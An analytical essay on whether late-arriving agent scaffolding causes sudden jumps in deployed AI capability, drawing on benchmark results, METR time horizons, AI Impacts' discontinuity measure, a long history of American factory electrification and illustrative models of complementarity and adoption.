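# Whether late-arriving agent scaffolding makes jumps in deployed AI capability more sudden

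## The question, and what counts as a sudden jump

Scaffolding is the software that people build around a trained AI model so that it can do practical work. It passes the model documents, runs the commands the model writes and keeps a record of what the model has done. In late 2025 the researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI systems, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The model scored 42%. About a week later, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they reported that the same model scored 78% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software.

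Trained models improve every few months. If the software that makes them useful arrives only once the models are already strong, what people can do with AI, including the harm they can do, might jump within weeks. It might not if builders use each improvement as it comes. Which of these happens matters to anyone who tests a model before its release, because the test covers the model with the software available that day, and next year's software may let the same model do much more.

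### Models and scaffolds

A *base model* is the trained AI model before anyone builds software around it. The term includes models that developers have trained further, for instance to follow instructions, although some writers exclude these. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a language model as essentially a machine for continuing text. Beyond what it learned in training, such a model can use only the text in its *context window*, the limited stretch of text it can process at one time. It can write a command to delete a file but cannot run the command. Dan McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, points out that the original ChatGPT of November 2022 had the same limits, with no tools or search.

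A *scaffold*, which many writers call a "harness", is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. An *agent* is a model running in a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the limiting case, an agent that may call its model only once and may do nothing in the outside world.

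Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who tried to measure how much scaffolds contribute to AI performance, list the parts of a scaffold as tools, context management, memory and instructions. The tools include a terminal for running commands, a file editor and web search. Context management means selecting what the model sees at each step, because a long task soon produces more text than the model can take in. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines the whole scaffold by this job, as a system that supplies everything useful for the next step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Memory consists of files or databases that keep notes from one step, or one day, to the next. The instructions include a system prompt, which is standing text placed before every task, and often skill documents, which are ready-made guides to particular kinds of job.

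Other parts of a scaffold use more computing to get better results. The software can call further models to handle pieces of the work, sample several answers to the same problem and take a majority vote, or have the model criticise its own draft. Triframe, a scaffold from the AI evaluation group METR, does several of these things before every action. One call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the software carries out only the highest-rated one. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) adds a verifier, which checks whether the task succeeded so that nobody has to rely on the model's own report. The same work treats the loop as indispensable, because without one the system answers once and stops.

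### One pass through the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's Michael Bolin (2026) follows a user's request through Codex, the company's coding agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the software.

1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the rules on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
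2. Codex sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool. In this case it returns a request to run a command that prints the README.
3. Codex runs the command on the user's computer.
4. It adds the request and the printed file to the end of the prompt.
5. If the prompt has grown past a set length, Codex compacts it, which means that it replaces the history with a shorter version.
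6. Codex sends the new prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no further request for a tool.

Bolin's example ends with a short note that the diagram is in place, but the real product is the changed file. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times on one request. Each time, the model works only from the prompt, so it loses whatever the scaffold drops from the history. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs nearly the same loop, which suggests that the design has become standard. Very little of it is complicated, and the hard part is deciding what to put in the prompt, which tools to offer and how to catch mistakes.

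### Latent capability, deployed capability and overhang

*Latent capability* is what a model could do with the best scaffold anyone could build for it. *Deployed capability* is what people get from AI in practice, given the scaffolds and working practices they have. Nobody can observe latent capability directly, but a test result sets a lower limit on it. How close that limit is to the model's latent capability depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolding or light further training. The 42% score on CORE-Bench was a poor guide to what the model could do, because it measured the model with one piece of software, under grading that later proved too strict on some tasks.

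An *overhang* is a gap between latent and deployed capability that a small further effort could close quickly. Companies often use the word without that condition. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. Kevin Scott of Microsoft also says that today's models can do more than people use them for, but he concludes that nobody should count on very fast deployment everywhere. Economics, governance and human habits also have to adjust, so even an enormous gap can close slowly.

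Gaps in software look easier to close. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements that developers make after the main training, including tool use, prompting methods and scaffolding. When these required further training, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So the total gap at any moment probably includes one part that a few good engineers could close in a month and another that depends on how fast whole organisations change. Only the first part is an overhang in the strict sense.

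A scaffold is a *complement* to the model, meaning that it makes the model more valuable when the two are used together, as redesigned factories did for the electric motor. Complements can come too early as well as too late. McAteer pictures two curves, one for what the scaffold demands of the model and one for what the model can deliver. In the spring of 2023, the scaffold was ahead, because programs such as AutoGPT gave models full autonomy before they could handle it. McAteer sees the first signs of a model ahead of its scaffold near the end of 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models.

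### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call AI progress sudden may mean that ability broke from its earlier trend, that it began to grow faster and kept doing so, or that it surprised observers who had not been measuring it. These claims need different evidence, and a late scaffold could make any one of them true without the others.

For breaks from trend there is a well-worked measure, in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which comes from a research group that studied the history of many technologies in order to judge what to expect of AI. The group calls such a break a *discontinuity* and states its size in years:

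size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more as substantial and jumps of a hundred or more as large. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends and found ten events that had produced a large and robust jump. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate of such jumps across all technology is presumably lower.

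The measure depends heavily on which curve one fits to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. It was 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential and fits the warships of the period.

AI Impacts' measure also doesn't count catching up to an earlier trend as a jump. If a quantity climbs by 2 units a year, stands still for ten years and then gains 20 units at once, the formula gives 20 ÷ 2 − 10, which is zero. So if deployed capability stalls for lack of good scaffolding and then returns to its old trend line within a month, the measure shows no jump, even though people using AI that month would experience one.

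The choice of what to measure matters just as much. AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. One could measure how much cotton a gin can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, or how much users actually clean in a day. The laboratory figure resembles latent capability and the users' figure resembles deployed capability, and the two may not jump together.

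A lasting rise in the growth rate is a different pattern, which can occur without any single remarkable step. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press. A recent example in AI is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. Skilled people first do most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes a human. Agents then attempt the same tasks, over a hundred of them and mostly in software. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

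A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours, not to how long the AI works alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Each figure describes a model together with a scaffold, which METR chooses after some trial runs, so the trend line already includes whatever scaffolds have added.

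*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, reports that horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about three and a half. This large change need not involve a jump at any point.

Growth this fast also makes AI Impacts' thresholds awkward to apply to AI. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon, the trend doubles every seven months, and after seven months a new scaffold raises the horizon to eight hours. That is three doublings, or 21 months of progress in 7, so the agent has jumped 14 months ahead of the trend. Most people in the field would call that dramatic. A ten-year jump would take about seventeen doublings beyond the trend, a factor of more than 100,000, which would turn one hour of work into a long human career. For AI, a jump of a year or two is already big, and the size in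 years is more informative than the label.

People can be surprised even when the curve hasn't changed. McAteer recalls that around Christmas 2025 engineers noticed that their agents had started to work. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), said that it "felt like a big jump" but was hard to pin down, because scaffolds, further training and models had all changed at about the same time. McAteer considers one possible explanation, that people finally had time off to try the newest tools. To the extent that this is right, the jump was in how much attention people paid to the tools.

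The CORE-Bench result is somewhat similar. Opus 4.5's best score on the leaderboard rose 36 points in about a week, but Claude Code had been available since February, so anyone already using the new model in it presumably had most of that ability from the start. The researchers then corrected faulty grading on a handful of tasks, which raised the score again, to 95%, without any change in what the agent could do.

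### Two expectations

The argument for sudden jumps is that base models keep improving whether or not anyone builds good software for them, so a late scaffold releases the gains from several generations of models at once. A longer delay leaves a larger overhang of unused capability to release. The argument for steady gains is that developers don't wait. Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to work out than the thing itself, so someone will make the worse version first, and it will already be very valuable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an economic reason for the same view (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas). If people can see that an advance would bring an outsized reward, they put effort into it early, until the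 effort required offsets much of the gain. New software also tends to replace slightly worse software already running on the same machines.

AI Impacts concedes that its economic argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that people foresee the reward, but an overhang is by definition ability that nobody has yet drawn out. Whether the argument holds therefore depends largely on how useful a half-good scaffold is. If it is about half as useful as a good one, builders benefit from every small improvement and have reason to start early. If it is close to useless, a model's unused ability can accumulate for some time before anyone has much reason to look for it.

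## Electric motors in American factories, 1880 to 1930

An electric motor did little for a factory laid out around a steam engine. The larger gains came only after owners rearranged the plant. American manufacturers made this change between about 1880 and 1930, slowly at first and then fast. Economists treat electricity as the standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, which is used across the economy, keeps improving and leads its users to further inventions.

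The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). To explain why computers had so far done little for productivity, David pointed out that electric power had also taken decades to raise it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts that the light bulb dates from 1879, but only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

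### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A typical factory of 1880 had a single steam engine or water wheel that turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, so machines were arranged around the shaft rather than in the order of the work. Half-finished goods went back and forth across the building, and often up and down between floors. The walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts. A change in one department could stop the whole plant.

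*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors entered this system in stages. At first, some owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept all the shafts and belts. The next stage was *group drive*, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft that drove a group of related machines. Owners could adopt it by adding motors to their existing equipment, and it remained popular until the 1920s. The last stage was *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor and wires replaced the shafts.

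Unit drive let owners put machines wherever they liked, so they could arrange them in the order of the work and move material through the plant in one direction. Single-storey buildings suited this layout best. The new buildings were also lighter and cheaper, because the walls no longer carried shafts. Workers could alter one department while the others kept running.

Factories saved little on power by electrifying. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites an estimate by Devine that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 survey. So most of the potential gain from electricity came from changing the factory's layout, and an owner who only replaced the engine with a motor got little of it. Changing the layout didn't always require a new building. The US Government Printing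 Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing building after it electrified.

### Why owners waited

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to old plant that still worked. An owner had already paid for the steam engine, the shafts and the building, so keeping them cost only fuel and repairs. A new electric plant had to save enough to cover its entire price, and in many factories it couldn't, even if it was clearly the better design. Unit drive also cost more to install than group drive. A Japanese study of spinning mills in 1923 put the extra equipment cost at 10% to 27%, before any savings on a new building.

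Electricity was also expensive, and many factories that wanted it had to generate their own. Between about 1910 and 1920, utilities built large central power stations and joined them into regional networks, helped by a political change that freed the utilities from most regulation by individual towns. After 1914–17, the real price of electricity fell substantially, and the central stations overtook the factories' own generators in capacity.

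Cheap labour probably also contributed to the delay. In the ten years before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States, and many factories could pay workers very little to carry materials. This follows from David and Wright's account of what happened when wages rose, though they don't list it among the causes of the delay. Lack of capital was another obstacle. Damron found that corporations were much more likely to use electricity than factories with a single owner or a few partners, mostly because corporations had more capital invested.

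Factory owners put off switching to electric motors because the change was not yet profitable for them, not because they were unaware of it. From the 1890s on, they could read about successful electric plants in trade journals.

### The surge of the 1920s

In the final phase, electricity's share of the power in American factories rose quickly, from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same ten years, *total factor productivity* in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by more than 5% a year, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous three decades. David and Wright call the change a "remarkable discontinuity".

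They give several reasons to connect the improvement with electricity. It was broad: 13 of the 14 main groups of industries sped up, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Capital per unit of output also rose in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. The fall accompanied the adoption of electric power, and is what one would expect if owners were getting rid of shafts, heavy walls and idle time.

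David and Wright think that motors were only part of the cause. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and Congress then restricted it in the early 1920s. After 1920 an hour of factory labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Electric plants with a continuous flow of material gave them another reason to do so, because one unreliable worker could hold up the whole line.

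Industries where output per worker rose faster also tended to be those where output per unit of capital rose faster. If employers had simply bought machines to replace expensive workers, output per unit of capital would have fallen as output per worker rose. David and Wright take this as a sign that the new factories and the new labour practices reinforced each other.

This is plausible, but the two changes came in the same decade, so American national figures can't separate them. Britain offers a partial check. Between 1913 and 1924, labour costs in British manufacturing rose roughly 4.5% a year after inflation, about as fast as in America, but factory productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. High wages alone evidently did not produce a surge as large as America's. Britain's national power grid also came later, mostly between 1929 and 1933,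 and British productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. This fits the explanation that cheap power had to arrive before productivity could surge.

### Counties with cheap power

National averages combine places that had cheap electricity with places that did not. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) separates them using census figures for 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas, at ten-year intervals from 1890 to 1940. In the early decades, utilities could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, and hydroelectric plants produced it most cheaply. A factory's access to cheap power therefore depended heavily on whether there was a hydroelectric plant nearby.

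Some industries also needed far more power than others. The researchers compared output per worker in an industry with high power needs and one with low needs, as measured in 1890, and checked whether the gap grew faster in areas within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helped a whole area, such as a good port, or a whole industry everywhere.

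By 1900 the industries with high power needs had gained an extra 4% in areas near a hydroelectric plant. By 1920 the figure was about 11%, and it stayed there until 1940. In 1880, before factories had electric motors, there was no such difference, and the later gains disappeared at about the distance from a plant where cheap power was no longer available. When the researchers compared industries without considering location, they found no clear benefit until 1930, roughly as earlier historians had. Factories that could get cheap electricity therefore benefited well before American industry as a whole did.

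Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the price and supply of power rather than the difficulty of reorganising a factory. Factories near the hydroelectric plants also reorganised early. Within about ten years, industries there had more capital per worker, fewer skilled craftsmen and a growing variety of occupations. In one of their examples, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, adopted electric power in 1894 because the river bank was too steep for it to use the water directly. General Electric developed the missing complement as soon as the mill had this strong reason to pay for it, designing motors that were reportedly at least six times as powerful as anything the company had built before.

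"Rapid" is loose here, because a census taken every ten years can't distinguish a gain that took six months from one that took eight years. The data also don't show which factories had group drive and which had unit drive. The local advantage stopped growing around 1920, just as national productivity began to surge. The method removes whatever raised productivity everywhere at once, so it can explain the early local gains much better than the surge.

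### What happened inside the mills

Damron's study looks more closely at individual factories, using 5,426 yearly records on 714 cotton mills from reports that North Carolina's labour department published between 1905 and 1926. Over the period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%. Damron compared each mill's output before and after it adopted electricity, and used the mills that did not switch in those years to account for changes that affected all mills.

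Mills that switched to electricity raised their output per worker by about 10% and their total factor productivity by about 9% relative to the others. Comparing each mill with itself removes lasting differences such as better management, which might have led to both earlier adoption and higher productivity. Mills that were more productive to begin with were also no quicker to switch. The mills that switched installed more power and more spindles per worker, but this explains only a small part of the gain. They did not run more night shifts, and there is no clear sign that they made better cloth. Damron infers that most of the improvement came from rearranging the machines, although the reports contain no floor plans that would confirm it.

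The most useful evidence on late complements comes from mills that were only partly electrified. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1% more. This suggests that a half-finished complement can be nearly useless. However, the estimate for mixed mills has a wide margin of error, so their true advantage might have been several percent. It also comes from comparing different mills, which is weaker evidence than following the same mills over time.

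Damron also found signs that old plant held owners back from switching to electricity. New mills installed electric power well before it became the industry's main source of power, and after 1915 the great majority did. Only 19 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 did without it, including three that had taken over an old factory and five in towns where no other mill had electricity. By 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77% of their power as electricity, against 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

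This partly contradicts Fiszbein and colleagues, who play down the cost of changing over. Like them, though, Damron found that factories close to a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, although the distance was shorter in North Carolina, at about 30 kilometres. Cheap power probably determined when a district could begin to electrify, and the age of its factories how long it then took.

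### How much of the growth came from motors

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated productivity for 38 sectors of the American economy between 1899 and 1941. Their main correction was for education. Workers had much more schooling by 1941 than in 1899, and earlier estimates had counted part of the benefit as productivity growth instead of better labour. With this correction, productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3% a year over the period, compared with the 1.7% that John Kendrick, the standard source, had calculated in 1961.

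Manufacturing productivity still shows a jump after the correction, from growth of 0.7% a year in the first decade of the century and none between 1909 and 1919 to 4.7% a year in the 1920s. But the part one can credit to electricity shrinks. Bakker and colleagues compared 19 manufacturing industries and found that those that added electric motors fastest also tended to speed up the most. The connection was moderate, and accounts for about 0.6 of the 4.7 percentage points. On the same estimate, productivity growth would still have risen by about 2.4 points in an industry with no increase in electric power per hour of work.

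Damron cites higher estimates, from a quarter to a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing, drawing on David's 1990 article and the published version of Bakker and colleagues' study. A rough calculation from the North Carolina mills gives a much lower number. If switching to electricity had raised every plant's productivity by 10%, the 30-point rise in electricity's share of factory power would have added about 3% to productivity over the decade, or 0.3% a year.

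That calculation probably misses a good deal of electricity's effect. Other industries may have gained more than cotton did. A plant that already had electric motors in 1919 could still move from group drive to unit drive in the 1920s without changing electricity's share of its power. Henry Ford's assembly line spread in the same years and worked better with wires than with shafts, so some gains from electricity may look like gains from the assembly line. Still, it is hard to see how motors alone could have lifted growth from under 1% to around 5%. Bakker and colleagues give most of the credit to an economy that was generally good at innovation, with skilled workers, strong competition and firms willing to scrap old equipment.

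### A jump, a faster decade or many small jumps

AI Impacts' formula for discontinuities gives very different results depending on how often productivity is measured. Productivity grew as much in the 1920s as it would have in roughly 53 years at the old rate of about 1% a year. Someone who had only the figures for 1919 and 1929 would therefore record a jump of 43 years. With annual figures and evenly spread growth, each year would show a jump of only about four years. Most of the 43-year jump comes from the gap between measurements. People at the time saw productivity rise unusually fast for ten years in a row, so "a faster decade" is a better description than "a jump".

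The growth rates before and after also matter. David and Wright use the older American figures in the table, and the revised ones come from Bakker and colleagues. David and Wright also report the Japanese figures, which are estimates by the economist Ryoshin Minami.

| Productivity growth in manufacturing, % a year | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, older figures | 0.2 (1909–19) | 5.3 (1919–29) | just under 2 (1929–37) |
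| United States, revised figures | 0.0 (1909–19) | 4.7 (1919–29) | 2.3 (1929–41) |
| Japan | 2.2 (1908–20) | 4.3 (1920–30) | 2.2 (1930–38) |

Part of the American surge looks like catching up. David and Wright suggest that the war disrupted investment and delayed the reorganisation of factories, which left more to do in the next decade. The revised figures fit this explanation well, since growth averaged about 2.4% a year over the 1910s and 1920s together, almost the same as in the 1930s. If one averages the wartime stall and the recovery that followed, manufacturing growth rose from about 0.7% a year to about 2.3% and stayed there for thirty years.

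Japan electrified at about the same time with less disruption, and its growth varied less, although an older set of estimates shows no surge there in the 1920s. By 1930 Japanese factories had switched to electric power more fully than American ones, partly because many small workshops went straight from hand work to electric motors. Japan and Britain could copy a design that American factories had spent decades working out.

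Productivity growth across the whole economy was not unusually fast in the 1920s. Bakker and colleagues estimate that productivity in the private economy grew 1.6% a year in the 1920s and 1.9% a year between 1929 and 1941. Manufacturing was only about a quarter of the economy, and the timing of growth differed in other sectors.

Individual plants changed more abruptly than any of these totals. A mill that had no electricity in one report had it in the next, and its output per worker was then about 10% higher on average. Damron's figure covers all the years after the switch, so it doesn't show how many months the gain took. But the mills switched at different times over 21 years. On average, fewer than 4% of them switched in any one year, so a 10% gain at each mill added only about 0.4% a year to the industry's productivity. The industry total therefore doesn't show how abrupt the change was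 for each owner.

### From factories to software

The forty-year delay is not a forecast for AI. *Computer and Dynamo* stresses that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent. The American surge followed a fall in the price of power, a boom in factory building and a sharp rise in wages, and there is no particular reason to expect a similar combination for AI agents.

Nor can the half-electrified cotton mills settle how useful a half-good scaffold is, which is a matter for measurement.

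The gradual rise in the total is harder to apply to AI. It happened because factories converted at different times, depending on when power lines arrived, how old the building was and whether the owner could raise the money. None of this holds back software. A company can release a new scaffold to all its users on the same day, and if most of them start using it within a month, their gains arrive together and the total jumps too. Changes in working practices are closer to the factory case, because firms will take different amounts of time to reassign jobs and change how they check work.

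The two cases also differ in what improved during the wait. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, much of the necessary electrical machinery already existed by 1900, but factories lacked cheap power over long distances. So the main improvement while owners waited was in the power supply, the missing complement. With AI, the models improve during the wait, so the gain from a late scaffold could be much larger, relative to what came before, than the 10% that a cotton mill got from its motors.

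## When a late complement produces a jump

A small calculation shows how much unused ability a late scaffold would release at once. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Let M be the longest task, in hours of human work, that a base model could complete with the best possible scaffold, and let S be the longest task that the available scaffold can support. A scaffold can limit task length by, for example, losing important notes on a long job or lacking a tool the job needs. Deployed capability, D, depends on both M and S. Suppose M starts at 1 hour and doubles every six months, while S stays at 1 hour until month 24, when someone releases a scaffold that supports 16-hour tasks.

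| Month | M (hours) | S (hours) | D if it is the smaller of M and S | D if it is √(M × S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 24, old scaffold | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 24, new scaffold | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If deployed capability is the smaller of the two, users see no progress for two years. The new scaffold then raises deployed capability from 1 hour to 16 hours in a single day. That is four doublings, or 24 months of progress at the model's rate.

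The last column assumes that the two inputs count equally and that each can partly make up for the other. For example, a strong model might keep its own notes in a file if the software offers no memory. Under this assumption, deployed capability has already reached 4 hours by month 24, and the new scaffold adds two doublings, or 12 months of progress.

A jump's size in months depends on which trend it is compared with. In the last column, deployed capability had been doubling only once a year, so the same two doublings would have taken 24 months at its earlier rate. AI Impacts' formula, which doesn't count catching up, could even give zero for the four-doubling case. Doublings are the safer unit because they don't depend on the choice of trend.

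### How much a weak scaffold holds back a strong model

The two formulas are points on a scale, and the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/M + 1/S), lies between them. It puts deployed capability at 1.9 hours just before the new scaffold arrives, which makes the jump about three doublings. With an ordinary average, a strong model can largely replace the scaffold, so deployed capability is already 8.5 hours and the jump is less than one doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI that speeds up its own development, gives the general rule that whether one input can hold back the result depends on how complementary the inputs are.

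There is some reason to expect agents to be near the strongly complementary end. Economists' "weak-link" models are also called O-ring models, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that output in these models is the product of the inputs, so it falls sharply if any one is missing.

Suppose a long task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. It finishes the whole task only 12% of the time. If the scaffold adds a check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step becomes 99% reliable and the agent finishes the task 82% of the time. A check that catches and repairs only half the errors raises the completion rate to 36%.

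Whole jobs can behave the same way. An agent that has to hand the work back to a person halfway through may save very little time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms divide work between people and AI, finds that when tasks are linked, firms can automate an entire chain at once. It also cites a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which jumps in automation come instead from how workers reallocate their time.

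A jump can also be smaller if the scaffold is not the only weak link. Let W be the longest task that a firm's working practices allow, perhaps because a manager has to review everything the agent produces. If deployed capability is the smallest of M, S and W, and W is 2 hours, the new scaffold brings one doubling instead of four. The other three come only when the firm changes its practices. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar result from the economist Charles Jones, that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI adds.

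*Against "argument from overhang risk"* applies this reasoning to a proposed pause in AI development. It argues that a sharp spike after the pause would be much less surprising if the pause had held back only one input than if many bottlenecks remained. Likewise, a late scaffold can release only the ability that nothing else is holding back.

### From the best-equipped user to the average user

The jump described so far is what a user sees after installing the new scaffold on the day it comes out. Other users take longer to install it. To see how this affects the average across users, suppose the model stays fixed at 16 hours, deployed capability is again the smaller of M and S, and the share of users with the new scaffold rises from 10% to 90%.

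A user with the new scaffold is four doublings ahead of a user with the old one. The average user is therefore 0.4 doublings above the old level at the start and 3.6 at the end, a gain of 3.2. If the change takes 18 months, steady progress at one doubling every six months would have brought 3 doublings, so the average user ends up only 0.2 doublings, or about five weeks, ahead of the trend, and the jump almost disappears. If the change takes 3 months, steady progress would have brought only half a doubling, so the average user ends up 2.7 doublings, or about 16 months, ahead, which is still plainly a jump.

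Averaging hours instead of doublings makes the slow case look even smoother. The average rises from 2.5 to 14.5 hours, or about 2.5 doublings, fewer than the trend would produce in 18 months.

However, holding the model fixed makes slow adoption look more reassuring than it is. Suppose models keep doubling every six months and the new scaffold works equally well with each new model. After the 18 months, the best-equipped users can delegate 128-hour tasks, seven doublings above the old level. The average user has gained 5.9 doublings, compared with 3 on trend. Slow adoption thus turns the jump into a year and a half of growth at about twice the usual rate, much as the gradual conversion of American factories spread out the gains from electric motors.

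The average is also the wrong measure for some purposes, because a single hacker who installs the new scaffold gets all four doublings on the first day.

### What a jump requires

For the case in which the model stands still while users switch, one line summarises the arithmetic:

doublings ahead of trend = stored doublings × share released × rise in use − months taken ÷ 6

The share released is 1 if deployed capability is the smaller of the two inputs and ½ if it is √(M × S). The slow example above works out to 4 × 1 × 0.8 − 18 ÷ 6 = 0.2. A jump therefore needs a large stored gap, strong complementarity, a scaffold that arrives all at once and fast copying, and weakness in any one of these can prevent it.

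Measured in doublings, the unused ability that builds up during a delay equals the delay divided by the model's doubling time, so the same delay matters more when models improve faster. If a scaffold is a year late, the unused ability is a factor of about 3 at the older pace of METR's time horizons and about 11 at the pace of early 2026.

How much of the gap was out of reach before the scaffolding arrived depends on how strongly the model and scaffolding complement each other. If capability is √(M × S) and adoption takes three months, the average user gets ahead of the trend by 1.1 doublings instead of 2.7.

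The scaffold also has to improve in one step. If developers had released four upgrades, one every six months, each doubling what the scaffold could support, deployed capability would have risen with the model. A late scaffold can also start out mediocre. If it supports 2-hour tasks in month 24 and then doubles every six months, as the model does, it stays three doublings behind. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks a similar question about whether developers who resume training large models after a pause catch up with where they would have been or only continue at the old rate.

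Fast copying is the easiest condition for software to meet. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that new prompting methods and scaffolds often need no retraining and no large experiments. The main input is clever people thinking of ways to get more out of existing systems. But this makes the previous condition harder to meet, because if a scaffold takes so little to develop, somebody can probably develop a rough version early.

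### How often other technologies have done this

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) answers its title question "No", based on a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress. It looked for cases in which an outside event stopped progress in a technology while an important input, such as the engine in a car, kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly.

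The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War turned industry to other work, and the record made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in that period, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of extremely rapid progress took it most of the way back to its old trend. Few people had much money at stake in the record, and AI Impacts suggests that if the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier.

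This is decent evidence against expecting jumps by default, but it applies imperfectly to late scaffolds. AI Impacts was interested in government pauses, so it excluded delays caused by technical difficulties within the technology. A scaffold is more likely to be late for technical reasons, because nobody has worked out how to build it.

One of the cases it set aside is therefore more relevant here. Most new generations of optical cable needed one significant design change. The step from the third generation to the fourth needed three at once, so it took longer to arrive and then brought faster growth. Scaffolds could follow the same path if, say, longer tasks need better memory, checking and tools, and none of these helps much alone.

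### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a jump for a related reason in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He uses "unhobbling" for improvements that draw out ability a base model already has. Besides scaffolding, these include training on human feedback, longer context windows and getting a model to reason step by step before it answers.

In one of his examples, scores on METR's agent tasks rose by a very large amount, but in stages, all with the same base model, GPT-4. The base model alone scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and further training, tools and scaffolding had raised this to nearly 40% by the time he wrote.

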